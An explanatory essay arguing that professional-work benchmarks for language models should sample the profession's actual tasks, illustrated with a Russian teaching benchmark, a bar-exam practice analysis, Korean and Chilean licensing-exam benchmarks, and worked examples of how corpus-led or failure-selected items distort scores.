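# Why language-model benchmarks for professional work should test what the profession requires, not what the model was trained on or fails at

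## What a benchmark score is meant to show, and the claim about its content

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, for scoring language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Each item has an answer key, which is the answer the benchmark's makers count as correct, or a scoring rule if more than one answer is acceptable. A program gives the model the items, grades the replies and reports a score, usually the percentage correct. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and people choosing a model for a law firm or a school read them.

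Items about professional work look much like exam questions. Kardanova, Ivanova and colleagues (2024) give an example in *A Novel Psychometrics-Based Approach to Developing Professional Competency Benchmark*, from the teaching benchmark they built in Moscow. A class is noisy and some pupils are wandering around. The teacher stops the lesson, praises a boy called Denis for behaving well and tells the others they are behaving badly. The model must choose from a list what may follow from the remark. According to the key, Denis's classmates will think worse of him, and he may start breaking the rules himself. A partly correct choice earns nothing.

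To a school, the item about Denis matters only as a small piece of evidence about whether the model can assist a teacher. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, describes every benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for a more abstract phenomenon. In GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school word problems, the task is to give a short answer, the metric is an exact match with the key, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adds that users do not really care how a system does on any particular mathematics benchmark, but whether it can do mathematics, since they may want it to file their taxes or teach their children.

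Getting from the score to that conclusion takes two steps. The first is statistical. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2026) gives the example of a model that answered 430 of 500 questions correctly. Those questions are a sample, so the 86% is an estimate of how the model would do on more questions of the same kind. The 95% margin of error is about three percentage points either way, and with 5,000 questions it would shrink to about one. The second step goes from questions of that kind to the ability itself, which has to show up in differently worded questions, in other formats and in the conditions of actual use. More questions of the same kind don't help with this step, since even fifty thousand items about boys like Denis would only measure how well a model does on such items.

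### Validity, and two ways to lose it

Validity is how far the evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a score. The idea comes from psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational measurement, where the standard reference is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by AERA, APA and NCME. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) argues that validity is a property of the meaning of scores, not of the test itself. A model's score on a set of teaching questions might be good evidence that it knows what pedagogy textbooks contain, but poor evidence that it could help a teacher with a class of thirty children.

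Evaluators should therefore decide what they want to conclude before they choose a benchmark. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, tells them to define precisely what they want to measure before looking for a benchmark. The guidance does not cover expert assessment of professional-level work, which is the harder part of the problem. For readers of other people's results, *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives three questions to ask: what is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match? Often the two do not match. *Measurement to Meaning*, a longer paper also by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), criticizes grand claims about general reasoning that rest on narrow sets of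 graduate-level exam questions.

Content validity is the part of validity that concerns how well a test's items represent the whole body of knowledge and tasks that the score is said to cover. Experts judge it by comparing the items with a description of the field. Messick requires items to be both relevant and representative. Representative items sample the field by functional importance, meaning what people in the job actually do and what sets experts apart from the rest. Relevance is much easier to achieve. Five hundred good questions on classroom discipline are all relevant to teaching, but a benchmark containing only those questions would be a bad test of a teaching assistant.

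That failure is one of Messick's two major threats to validity. Psychometricians call it construct underrepresentation, which means that a test leaves out part of the construct, the ability or knowledge it should measure. For example, a benchmark underrepresents "coding ability" if the model only completes short Python functions and never debugs or reviews anyone's code. The gap can be hard to see when the items come from an exam for people. Fauss (2025), in *How Do We Evaluate Large Language Models?*, points out that a critical-thinking test for humans will likely assume that everyone who takes it can count and knows the cardinal directions. Test writers don't include items for skills they expect every candidate to have. A model may lack those skills, and an exam borrowed from humans would not reveal it.

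Messick's other threat is construct-irrelevant variance, in which something unrelated to the ability being tested affects the score. For example, a musician in a sight-reading test might play excellently because they already know the piece by heart, so the examiner learns nothing about their sight-reading. Messick calls this irrelevant easiness. Irrelevant difficulty is the opposite, as when a science test contains so much dense prose that poor readers fail it however much science they know. For language models, Bean and colleagues give the example of a strict output format, which can make a model lose marks on a question it has essentially answered correctly.

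Stanford AIMS Lab puts the problem in an equation. A model's result on an item is

Y = λθ + γN + z

where θ is the ability of interest, N is some nuisance, such as a bias toward the first option in a list, and z is whatever is peculiar to that one item. The weights λ and γ set how strongly the ability and the nuisance bear on the item. Over many items the z terms tend to cancel out. The γN terms need not, because the same nuisance enters item after item, and if it mostly pushes in one direction a longer test just makes the wrong number steadier. Where evaluators can observe the nuisance they can deal with it, for instance by shuffling the order of the options. Where they cannot, a single benchmark gives them no way to tell it apart from the ability.

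A benchmark is contaminated when a model's training data includes its items or close copies of them. The model is then like the musician who already knows the piece. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models score close to the highest result achieved on it and their scores are statistically indistinguishable.

### The claim

Kardanova and colleagues base their method for designing benchmarks for professional work on evidence-centered design, a procedure from educational testing. Test makers first state the competence they want to assess, then work out what kind of task would bring it out, and then decide what in the responses will count as evidence. The claim about content belongs to the second step. Kardanova and colleagues write that benchmark content should align with "the standard of knowledge and skills" that a model must meet before it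 can give people in the field effective help, not with the text the model was trained on. They also say that test makers should not deliberately write tasks the model cannot answer. They warn that with either approach, the tasks stop reflecting what matters in human work, and the outcome may be "high performance that is not useful to humans or that quickly becomes obsolete".

The whole passage takes up a few sentences, and the authors cite no experiment for it. It is an argument from the theory of testing, and it has more steps than its length suggests:

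1. People read the score on a professional benchmark as a measure of usefulness in that profession.
2. That reading needs items that represent the profession's work.
3. Choosing items by what the training corpus covers breaks the representation.
4. Choosing items by what models fail breaks it too.
5. Scores from benchmarks made in either way therefore mislead their readers or soon expire.

Premise 1 limits the scope of the argument. A laboratory that lists its model's failures to decide what to fix next does not need a representative list, and the claim gives it no reason to change anything. The problem arises when someone publishes the percentage and a headteacher takes it as a measure of how good an assistant the model is.

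Premise 2 is weaker than it looks. Messick holds that validity cannot rest on any one form of evidence, but also does not require any particular form, as long as the evidence as a whole is convincing. Evidence about content is one form, and evidence about prediction is another. Fauss notes, for example, that scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, correlate well with later academic success. If scores on an unrepresentative benchmark reliably predicted how much a model helped teachers, a school could justifiably use them. When nobody has shown such a link, a careful reader should ask for representative content. Kardanova and colleagues, citing earlier work on psychometrics and AI, note that many benchmarks give no basis for predicting how a model will do on unforeseen tasks.

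Premises 3 and 4 are factual claims. If a training corpus happened to cover a profession's tasks in the same proportions as the job does, choosing items by what the corpus covers would not distort the score. If models failed evenly across the whole job, the failed items would be a harder but still fair sample of it. Either would be a lucky coincidence, and without one the score shifts by an amount that can be calculated, as an example with invented numbers can show.

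Suppose that half of a teaching assistant's work is preparing materials and the other half is dealing with pupils, and that a model gets 90% of items right on materials and 40% on pupils. On a representative benchmark, with half its items from each, the model scores 65%. If the makers instead take four fifths of the items from materials, because the web is full of lesson plans and worksheets and such items are easy to write, the same model scores 80% without having improved at anything.

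Selection by failure again starts from 100 representative items, but keeps only those the model gets wrong. That leaves 5 on materials and 30 on pupils. The model scores zero on this set, which doesn't show that it is useless, since it got 65 of the original 100 right. The developers then train on problems of this kind until a new version gets 32 of the 35 right, or 91%. That score could mean either that the new version has learned to deal with pupils, or that it has picked up the quirks of those 35 items and would still get about 65% on a fresh representative set.

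The example also shows that Kardanova and colleagues have run two arguments together. They name two bad ways of choosing content and then attach a single consequence, high performance of a doubtful kind. That consequence follows directly for content led by the corpus, where the score is too high from the day of release. For content selected by failure, the immediate effect is the reverse. The score starts low, and it becomes high only if developers see the failures and fix them, which is a prediction about what developers will do and how fast, and needs evidence of its own. The early mistakes differ too. A buyer who trusts a corpus-led benchmark may adopt a model that disappoints, while a buyer who trusts a fresh failure-selected one may turn down a model that would have served perfectly well. "Not useful to humans" is mainly a complaint about the corpus-led kind. "Quickly becomes obsolete"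 fits the failure-selected kind better, if one takes it to mean that the score soon stops telling anybody much. (Read literally, it is the model's performance that goes out of date, which is harder to make sense of.)

### What "cannot answer" may mean

Kardanova and colleagues do not define the tasks that a model "cannot answer", and a good deal hangs on the phrase.

It may mean that current models get the item wrong. The item has a correct answer that a competent teacher could give, and next year's model may well give it too.

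It may mean that the item has no answer. For example, a parent asks whether a child should repeat the school year but leaves out the child's age, marks and reasons for falling behind, or somebody asks for the main finding of a study that nobody carried out. Training can't teach a model the correct answer to such an item, because there isn't one. A good assistant abstains here, either by declining to answer or by pointing out what is missing.

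Or it may mean that nobody knows the answer yet. One such question is whether the children who learned to read this year with a new piece of software will be better readers at thirty. Until the answer is known, benchmark makers can't write an answer key and can score only whether the model's response states that the question is open.

The account of how a benchmark starts hard and then goes stale as developers fix the failures is about items that current models get wrong. It does not apply neatly to unanswerable items, where the model has to learn when not to answer. Premise 4 is an objection to choosing any item because models fail it, so it does not count against unanswerable items as such. Teachers often get questions that leave out necessary facts, and a benchmark maker who worked strictly from the demands of the job might well include some.

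The makers of the teaching benchmark probably had ordinary failures in mind. Their rules required each question to contain all the information needed to answer it, and reviewers had to confirm that the keyed answer was definitely correct. Together, these requirements exclude both the parent's question and the one about reading at thirty. But the makers did not entirely follow their own advice. They deliberately left out very simple factual questions because models were already known to do well on them, which is a mild form of choosing by failure. They suggest that this may help explain why the model they tested unexpectedly did worse on recalling facts than on understanding them.

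## Building test content from a professional standard

A professional standard states what a practitioner must know and be able to do. Without one, a benchmark maker who sets out to test what teachers need will test whatever the item writers happen to think of. Standards come in several forms, and some leave the test maker much less work than others.

Government occupational standards list the duties of a job. Russian employers use the country's Professional Standards to manage staff, and Kardanova and colleagues based their benchmark mainly on the standard for teachers. They reproduce duties from it without figures for how often a teacher performs each one or how much depends on it. Such a list helps a test maker decide which duties to cover, but not how many items to write for each.

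Licensing outlines, the published plans of exams that people must pass before they may practice, do have such figures. In the 2026 plan for the American nursing exam, for example, management of care accounts for 15% to 21% of the content, the same as in 2023, according to ATI (2026), a company that prepares nursing students for the exam. NCSBN (2025), the association of nursing regulators behind the exam, based the plan on a 2024 practice analysis, a panel's judgment, and feedback from its member boards. A practice analysis is a study in which researchers question or observe practitioners to find out which tasks and knowledge their work requires, how often, and with what consequences.

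Task databases are broader and cruder. The best known is O*NET, in which the US Department of Labor describes the work and the worker requirements for every job in the American economy, including the many that need no license. It is useful for drafting a list of tasks. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which develops licensing exams for American lawyers, describes using it this way in its *Phase 2 Report of the Testing Task Force*. The organization compiled a list of lawyers' tasks from O*NET and seven other kinds of source, including job advertisements. Three focus groups of lawyers then corrected the list.

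### From a survey of lawyers to an exam

That list was the start of a practice analysis for a new bar exam. After a trial with 82 people, the survey covered 179 tasks, 77 areas of knowledge, 36 skills and personal qualities and 24 kinds of software. Few lawyers would have completed all of it, so each respondent got one of four parts at random.

Almost 31,000 people opened the survey between August and October 2019, and 14,846 of them gave usable answers. About a fifth had held a license for three years or less, and they rated their own work. The others rated the work of new lawyers they had supervised or worked with. Everyone rated each task for frequency, from 0 (not applicable) through 1 (about once a year or less) to 4 (weekly or more), and for criticality, from 0 to 3, where 3 meant that doing the task well was essential.

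New and experienced lawyers ranked the tasks in nearly the same order. Their frequency ratings correlated at 0.97 and their criticality ratings at 0.90. They agreed less about how many new lawyers do each task. On average, 52% of new lawyers said a task was part of their job, while experienced lawyers put the figure at 66%. NCBE suggests that some experienced lawyers may assume new lawyers do work that they don't, or that some new lawyers had not yet encountered the rarer tasks.

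The examiners then decided to consider a task for the exam if at least half of either group reported it, which left 133 of the 179. This rule kept 67 of 74 litigation tasks but only 19 of 41 business and contract tasks. It also works against specialized tasks. Only 35% of respondents reported drafting wills and similar documents, but 95% of specialists in wills and estates and 68% of family lawyers did. NCBE treats a case like this as a reason to keep a task that fails the rule, so the cutoff was a starting point for the panel's discussion.

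According to NCBE, a task should carry more weight if more people perform it, if they perform it more often, and if it is more critical. Turning this principle into numbers requires some further choices. The example below divides 100 items among three invented tasks.

| Invented task | Share who do it | Frequency rating | Criticality rating | Items, multiplying all three | Items, using real yearly counts | Items, criticality alone |
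|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research case law | 90% | 4 (weekly) | 2.5 | 67 | 94 | 31 |
| Draft a contract | 60% | 2 (quarterly) | 2.5 | 22 | 5 | 31 |
| Seek an emergency court order | 50% | 1 (yearly) | 3 | 11 | 1 | 38 |

The first column divides the 100 items in proportion to each task's share times frequency times criticality (9, 3 and 1.5). But the frequency scale rates a weekly task only four times as high as a yearly one, though it comes up about fifty times as often. If real counts of 50, 4 and 1 a year replace the ratings, research dominates the test. If tasks are weighted only by how bad it is to get them wrong, the emergency order becomes the largest topic. All three columns come from the same survey answers, so a practice analysis can rule out many unreasonable blueprints but does not determine a single correct one.

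(A blueprint is the table that fixes how many items a test has for each content area and each level of difficulty or depth.)

NCBE's *NextGen UBE Blueprint* (2025), which governs the new exam from July 2026, is simpler than the ratings might suggest. The exam has 120 multiple-choice questions, with about 15 on each of eight subjects, such as contract law, evidence and torts. These questions are worth 49% of the score. Sets of questions about a shared scenario are worth 21%, and three legal writing or research tasks of about an hour each are together worth 30%. The ratings seem to have affected which subjects were included more than how much each one counts.

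The exam also omits or reduces some of what lawyers rated highly. Integrity was among the most critical qualities in the survey, but NCBE observes that it is hard to teach and harder to measure reliably. An exam can include only the parts of a standard that someone has found a way to test. Professional ethics was among the highest-rated areas of knowledge, but it is not one of the eight subjects. Instead, examiners test selected ethics rules in the scenarios about advising and negotiating for clients.

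NCBE's bar exam outline puts a star next to topics that candidates must know from memory. For the rest, NCBE may supply the statutes and cases. Anyone building a benchmark must also decide what to supply and what to test from memory. This choice can change the results a lot, and a model used in a law firm may well have access to the documents.

### From the standard to the item

Kardanova and colleagues worked through evidence-centered design in six steps.

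They first stated the competence as observable actions, which ruled out descriptions such as "understands pedagogy". From the Russian teacher standard they picked out nine duties that a school might hand to an assistant, including grading homework, suggesting classroom activities and doing much of the record-keeping. They condensed these into six outcomes. Two concern work with pupils, such as preparing assignments that show what a pupil has learned, and the other four concern advice to the teacher, such as choosing materials for a lesson or reporting on attendance and marks.

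Experts then listed the content by dividing the field into 16 areas, including classroom management, feedback tools, multicultural education and methods of teaching mathematics, and breaking each area into smaller units. They worked from textbooks and university syllabi, so the 16 areas resemble the course catalog of a teacher-training college. Traditional approaches to teaching have their own area, with eight units. No area is devoted to keeping records or writing reports, although both were on the list of duties.

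The team took three levels of depth from Bloom's taxonomy, a 1956 ranking of educational goals from simple recall upward. Reproduction means returning a fact or definition, understanding means interpreting a situation, as in the item about Denis, and application means solving a new problem. In one application item, a young teacher's first-grade class includes children from migrant families who speak little Russian, and the model has to decide how she should talk to them. The keyed answer is to talk to them constantly, in different situations, using simple words for what is happening.

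The blueprint then linked outcomes, content units and levels. Each area was planned to have about 250 items and ended up with between 227 and 259. Project-based learning therefore counts about as much as classroom management, regardless of how much time teachers spend on each. A survey of Russian teachers might have supported that split, but the paper reports none. Application items make up 66% of the area on teaching computer science and 12% of the area on pupils with disabilities, so a model's scores in those two areas differ partly because the items test different levels.

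The team recruited 34 university professors, school principals and teachers, 14 of them with doctorates, and trained them to write the test items. The team planned to have two specialists per area. The writers based wrong options on mistakes they had seen in their own work. An item could have four to seven options, or more, and one or several could be correct.

The last step was a three-phase review. Subject supervisors checked that each item matched its place in the blueprint and that its answer key was right. Testing specialists checked how it was written, and then the project's managers checked it against special rules for testing language models. Items that failed went back for revision, and the team checked every item for plagiarism. The project produced 3,936 new items in Russian.

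In 2024 the team gave the items to GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old. They told it that it was a professional teacher in Russia taking a bachelor's-level exam and should return only the letters of the correct options. It got 39.2% of the items right.

### What is wrong with the pedagogy benchmark

Kardanova and colleagues give the number of items as both 3,936 and 3,963. The 1,541 correct answers they report are 39.2% of 3,936 and 38.9% of 3,963, so 3,963 looks like a typo with two digits swapped.

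A more serious slip concerns the depth levels. The paper reports 43.9% for reproduction, 48.2% for understanding and 41% for application. All three are higher than the overall 39.2%, and no weighting of three numbers can give an average below the smallest of them. Anyone can work out the right figures from the paper's own results for each area and its counts of items:

| Level | Correct | Items | Recomputed score | Score in the paper |
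|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | 297 | 713 | 41.7% | 43.9% |
| Understanding | 757 | 1,891 | 40.0% | 48.2% |
| Application | 487 | 1,332 | 36.6% | 41% |
| All items | 1,541 | 3,936 | 39.2% | 39.2% |

This removes the surprising result that GPT-4 did worse at recalling facts than at understanding them. It did slightly better at recall, by a margin too small to mean anything, so there is no surprising result for the authors to explain. GPT-4 still did worse on application items, but the drop of about three and a half points is weak evidence for their conclusion that the model mainly reproduces its training data and struggles to use it.

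The published table of results by area also omits two of the 16 areas. The same recomputation gives 27.4% for educational program design and 27.6% for educational technologies, both lower than any area in the table. Classroom management was the highest, at 61%.

The model's score of 39.2% is hard to interpret because the authors report no results from teachers and the scoring was severe. An item with five options, any number of which may be correct, has 31 possible answers, and the model got no partial credit. Good teachers might have scored 80% under those rules, or 45%. The authors conclude that the model's expertise is insufficient for educators to rely on, but they list a comparison with people as future work. Because they tested only one model, they also could not estimate which items are hard or which ones separate strong models from weak ones, and they left the statistical analysis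 of the items to a further article.

The format does not fit the competence very well either. All six outcomes are things an assistant produces, such as a learning program, a set of assignments or a report, but all 3,936 items are multiple-choice. Kardanova and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice questions may miss more complex thinking, which is a large concession for a benchmark built to show whether a model can prepare a lesson.

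Besides leaving out simple factual questions, the team departed from its own rule by advising test writers to avoid sources and authors that had become popular with general readers. Both choices push the content toward what a model is less likely to know. There was a decent reason to avoid popular sources, since a model may have seen them so often that we learn little from a correct answer. But teachers use popular books too, and if a well-known author matters to the job, a test based on the job should include that author. Without the missing items, it is impossible to tell how much this lowered the score.

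These problems show that a benchmark can start from a professional standard and drift away from it at almost every later step, but they don't invalidate the method. The arithmetic doesn't depend on where the content came from, and a survey of teachers could fix the weights.

### Other ways to start from a standard

Three other benchmarks draw on different sources. *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy et al., 2026) uses frameworks that language teachers already use. KMMLU-Pro, introduced in *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO* (Hong, Kim et al., 2025), takes its questions from official licensing exams in South Korea. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Lelièvre, Waldock et al., 2025) uses exams that Chile's education ministry sets for working teachers.

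| Benchmark by | Source of the content | Items | Answer format | Best score reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kardanova and colleagues | Russian teacher standard | 3,936 | Multiple choice | 39.2% (GPT-4, the only model tested) |
| Edgell and colleagues | Five frameworks for language teaching | 1,000 | Written answer, graded on a list of criteria | 85.5% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Hong and colleagues | 14 Korean professional licenses | 2,822 | Multiple choice | 78.1% (OpenAI's o1) |
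| Lelièvre and colleagues | Chilean teacher exams | 1,143 | Multiple choice | 88.8% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, general questions only) |

The scores in the last column are not comparable with each other, and those from Korea and Chile date from 2025.

L2-Bench comes closest to having a model do the work. The model might have to write a lesson plan or feedback for a learner of a certain age and level in a school with certain equipment. Another language model then marks the answer against criteria worth up to ten points each and deducts points for faults such as cultural insensitivity. Edgell and colleagues drew 12 competencies from the five frameworks, wrote tasks with the help of AI, and asked practitioners to rate how authentic the tasks were. The 221 raters, from 45 countries, gave them 4.42 out of 5.

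That is more outside checking than the Moscow team reports, though it covered 474 of the 1,000 tasks, with about three raters for each. The ratings are also mainly evidence of relevance. A teacher who calls a task authentic confirms that such tasks occur, but this doesn't settle whether the 12 competencies deserve equal space. The tasks were produced in batches with up to 12 for each competency, so here too the weights seem to result from how the tasks were produced. The weights affect the overall score because all the models did better at planning lessons and activities than at conversation and giving feedback. A language school that mostly wants a conversation partner for its students would learn more from the conversation results than from the 85.5%.

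An advantage of KMMLU-Pro is that the professions had already chosen the content and decided what counts as good enough. Hong and colleagues apply the official pass rules, which for most of the licenses require at least 40% in every subject and 60% on average. On plain accuracy, o1 ranked just ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by 78.1% to 77.7%, but it would have earned only 10 of the 14 licenses, while Claude would have earned 12. Three other models scored above 85% on the pharmacists' exam but failed it because they did not reach the minimum in its law subject. An average score would hide this gap in knowledge that pharmacists need.

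Reusing existing exams also has drawbacks. Hong and colleagues could use only multiple-choice questions in text form, so they left out the essays and some of the questions with images. Published exam questions may also end up in training data, and they try to limit this risk by replacing the questions every year.

### Whose standard, and which country?

KMMLU-Pro also shows how much professional knowledge depends on the country. Hong and colleagues compared models' scores on it with their scores on a Korean translation of MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions largely from the English-speaking world. In medicine, models did about as well on the Korean exams as on the translated questions. In law they did far worse on the Korean exams, and no model passed the one for judicial scriveners, a Korean legal profession with no exact American equivalent. Property registration differs between Korea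 and the United States in a way that anatomy does not. A benchmark of translated American law questions would have led a Korean law firm to greatly overestimate how well the models knew Korean law.

The Chilean benchmark took the opposite approach. It began with 9,978 questions from 192 exams. After duplicates were removed, a pedagogy expert excluded questions that depended on Chilean legislation or culture. The team also dropped about a tenth of the remaining questions, which most of 36 models had failed and which proved flawed on review. Excluding the Chile-specific questions makes the benchmark easier to use in other countries, as intended, but it no longer follows the Chilean standard, and nobody has checked it against any other country's. A score of 89% therefore covers only the parts of the Chilean teacher exams that would make sense in any country.

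Lelièvre and colleagues estimate that trainee teachers would score about 50% on the same questions. This estimate is rough because they had no results for individual questions and had to assign each one the average score of the exam it came from. It also doesn't cover the questions they removed, and a teacher in Chile would presumably do rather better on Chilean school law.

There is no universal professional standard, which limits what a benchmark score can show but doesn't make the method useless. A benchmark built from the Russian standard for teachers supports a conclusion about assistants for Russian teachers. Extending that conclusion requires showing that the work is the same elsewhere, which will be easy for anatomy and practically impossible for tax law.

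The same problem exists within a country. In the NCBE survey, 92% of real estate lawyers and 11% of criminal appeals lawyers reported drafting or negotiating business agreements, so no single set of weights suits both groups. Publishing scores by area solves this by letting buyers apply their own weights. If a model gets 80% on contracts and 40% on criminal law, it scores 60% with equal weights. For a firm that does 90% contracts and 10% criminal work, the score is 76%, and for a firm with the opposite mix it is 44%. This only works if each area has enough items. With 15 items, the margin of error on a score near 50% is about 25 points either way, and with 250 it is about six. The Moscow benchmark's size is a strength here.

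### Experts who disagree

People still have to interpret a standard, and test makers are often careless about whom they ask. Beck (2020), in *Ensuring content validity of psychological and educational tests*, reviewed 72 reports on how developers had built tests. Developers often seemed to choose experts somewhat arbitrarily, and they asked them imprecise questions. When experts contradicted each other, developers almost never had a criterion for deciding who was right. Beck thinks averaging the experts' ratings doesn't help much, because the average is rarely a reliable guide to whether an item is any good.

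The benchmarks above give him more evidence. The Chilean set depended on one pedagogy expert's selections. For L2-Bench, practitioners judged whether a model's answer met each criterion, and they agreed 89.8% of the time. Agreement by chance is high when most of the verdicts are the same. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for this, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and here it was 0.362. Edgell and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to some raters being stricter than others and to the subject itself, where good teachers differ. Both explanations may be true, but practitioners also passed the experts' own model answers on only about 81% of the criteria. The marking is too uncertain to justify choosing between the top two models based on scores of 85.5% and 84.1%, and Edgell and colleagues warn that gaps of this size may not be real.

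Beck advises test developers not to ask experts for facts the developers can reliably establish themselves, such as whether a task occurs on the job and how often. Whether the task is important remains a judgment. His advice favors practice analysis over a committee with a syllabus. It also favors watching people work where possible, since seniors and juniors in the lawyers' survey were 13 points apart on who does what.

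Someone who picks test items from the training corpus or from a model's failures, instead of from a professional standard, still needs an expert to write the answer key and judge whether each item matters. Experts would still disagree about these decisions, and their disagreements would be harder to see because nobody had written down what the test was supposed to cover.

### An assistant is not a whole professional

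Professional standards cover an entire job, but a school or law firm may want a model for only a few parts of it. Kardanova and colleagues therefore selected the duties that a teacher could delegate. That is sensible, but the selection is a weak point because it will go out of date sooner than the standard it came from. In 2024 it may have seemed obvious that an assistant would suggest activities and not run them, but schools will delegate more as models improve. It seems better to base the test on the full standard and mark the duties that can be delegated, so that a later team can mark more of them without starting again.

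NCBE's *Overview of Recommendations* calls for content specifications that match the bar exam to minimum competence for entry-level practice. A client might reasonably want more than the minimum from a tool that a partner in the firm will rely on. The exam also covers too little for a model because it was designed for people who have been to law school and whose character bar admission agencies investigate separately. A model that passes has met only the written part of the requirements for admission.

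A third complaint is that exams mostly test knowledge of the subject, which language models are good at, and neglect practical skill. Kardanova and colleagues cite this as the main argument against comparing models and people on professional exams. It is a good argument against copying exams but a much weaker one against using professional standards, because the lawyers' most common tasks included investigating facts and weighing the strengths of a client's case, and a benchmark maker can test those in ways that a bar exam can't.

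### The argument for following the money

The most direct criticism of occupational standards comes from SemiAnalysis, a firm that writes about chips and AI. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced the *GDPx* benchmark in November 2026 and argued that it is a mistake to build a general-purpose test from shares of GDP or from the O*NET taxonomy. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can use the strongest models profitably, so they think anyone tracking those models' progress should test them where they will have the most impact. They chose 11 fields for GDPx, including chip design, cybersecurity, finance and law, and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12% on the benchmark.

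This argument is fairly persuasive for an investor, or for a laboratory deciding what to work on. There is no obvious reason why a measure of the frontier should cover every occupation in proportion to its payroll. But the argument explicitly depends on that goal, and it is about which professions to test. Professional standards are meant to settle what to ask once a profession is chosen. A tax office or an estate agency can't use GDPx to find out whether a model can help its staff, because GDPx has no items on their work.

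Choosing law as a valuable sector does not settle which legal tasks to include. Kan and colleagues report that their legal and finance tasks are so hard that virtually every model scores exactly zero. New lawyers research case law and interpret regulations for clients nearly every week. Some models are surely better at this than others, but a firm choosing between them would learn nothing from scores of zero. A standard for legal work would have included ordinary tasks as well as very hard ones. Even if ordinary tasks no longer distinguish the best models, as Kan and colleagues might reply, a buyer would be glad to know that several models can do the work, and could then choose the cheapest.

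### A blueprint of 1,000 items

To compare ways of choosing content, suppose that the education ministry of a small country wants to test models as assistants for its teachers. It asks teachers to rate their tasks, selects those an assistant could do, and uses the ratings to draw up a blueprint for a 1,000-item test.

| Content | Items | How well documented |
|---|---|---|
| General teaching methods and child development | 150 | Widely |
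| Exercises and explanations in standard school subjects | 250 | Widely |
| The national curriculum and its assessment rules | 250 | Rarely |
| Support for pupils with special needs under national law | 200 | Rarely |
| Typical difficulties of pupils who speak a regional language at home | 150 | Rarely |

The test has 400 items on widely documented content, which fills textbooks and websites in many languages, and 600 on local or rarely documented content. Rarely documented content appears in a few official papers in the national language, or teachers learn it from colleagues. Every item has a correct answer that a competent teacher in the country could give.

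The ministry set the number of items in each row by what teachers said about their work. It did not aim for 400 and 600, and somebody added the last column afterwards as a description. The blueprint would still have 250 items on the country's assessment rules if the web held ten times as many pages about them.

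## Content that follows the model's training data

Suppose the ministry hires a contractor to write the 1,000 items and forgets to send the blueprint. The contractor's writers can produce items on child development or fractions quickly, because any textbook has the answers. Items about pupils who speak the regional language take much longer. The writers end up with 850 items on widely documented content and 150 on local or rarely documented content. A model gets 90% of the widely documented items right and 45% of the others. With the ministry's mix it would score

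0.40 × 90% + 0.60 × 45% = 63%

and on the contractor's test it scores

0.85 × 90% + 0.15 × 45% = 83%.

Every one of the contractor's items may be new, correct and relevant to teaching. The extra 20 points come from the mix alone.

Corpus-led content like this is easy to confuse with contamination, where the model has already seen the items. Suppose 100 of the ministry's rarely documented items leaked onto the web and a developer unknowingly trained a model on them. If the model then got all 100 right instead of 45, its score on the ministry's test would rise from 63% to 68.5%. Replacing the leaked items would bring the score back to 63%, but the model would still score 83% on the contractor's test if its items were replaced with new ones on the same subjects.

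Developers can also train a model for a known test without having any of its items, by generating thousands of practice questions on the same subjects and in the same formats. The harm depends on the test and on what the model learns. Practice across the ministry's whole blueprint might teach a model a good part of the job, while practice for the contractor's test would mostly improve what the model could already do. Or the model may learn little besides the test's style. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that training on reworded test items raised scores by up to 22 points on MuSR, a set of reasoning problems about short stories, but did not change scores on a control benchmark.

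### Why accuracy follows the training data

Language models learn a fact better the more often it appears in their training text. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They used a program to count the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, for two large sets of factual questions. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around ten thousand.

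The document counts were rough, since only about 60% of the 300 documents the researchers checked by hand had any bearing on the question. The models did worst on the questions with the fewest documents, but people who could read the source text did best on them, which suggests that these questions aren't inherently harder. The researchers also deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of one corpus, and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. This model did much worse than one trained on the full corpus on questions that originally had many documents, but the deletion made little difference on questions that had few, because both models did badly on those. This is good evidence that having relevant documents in the training data makes a model more accurate.

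They also found that, across five training corpora, the questions with the most relevant documents in one corpus tended to have the most in the others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. The contractor therefore doesn't need to know which corpus a developer used. Items on well-documented subjects will raise nearly every model's score, so comparing models with each other won't reveal the problem.

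### Has the effect weakened?

Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a model like BLOOM would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters (10<sup>15</sup> in their introduction) to match people on rare questions. The estimate now looks far too pessimistic, though later studies used different questions.

*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public, so it was possible to count how often each name appeared there. It used four-option questions, on which guessing gives 25%, to compare accuracy on the most frequent names with accuracy on names that appeared exactly once. The 7-billion-parameter model got 86.5% on the frequent names and 53.6% on the rare ones. The 32-billion-parameter model got 92.2% and 68.2%, which narrowed the gap from 33 points to 24. Even a single mention was often enough for the model to recognize the answer.

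A model's size seems to matter more than its age for accuracy on obscure facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Among 100 open models with known release dates, newer ones did no better than older ones of the same size. A ministry that runs a small model on its own computers, perhaps to protect pupils' data, therefore can't count on a newer model of the same size to be more accurate on obscure facts.

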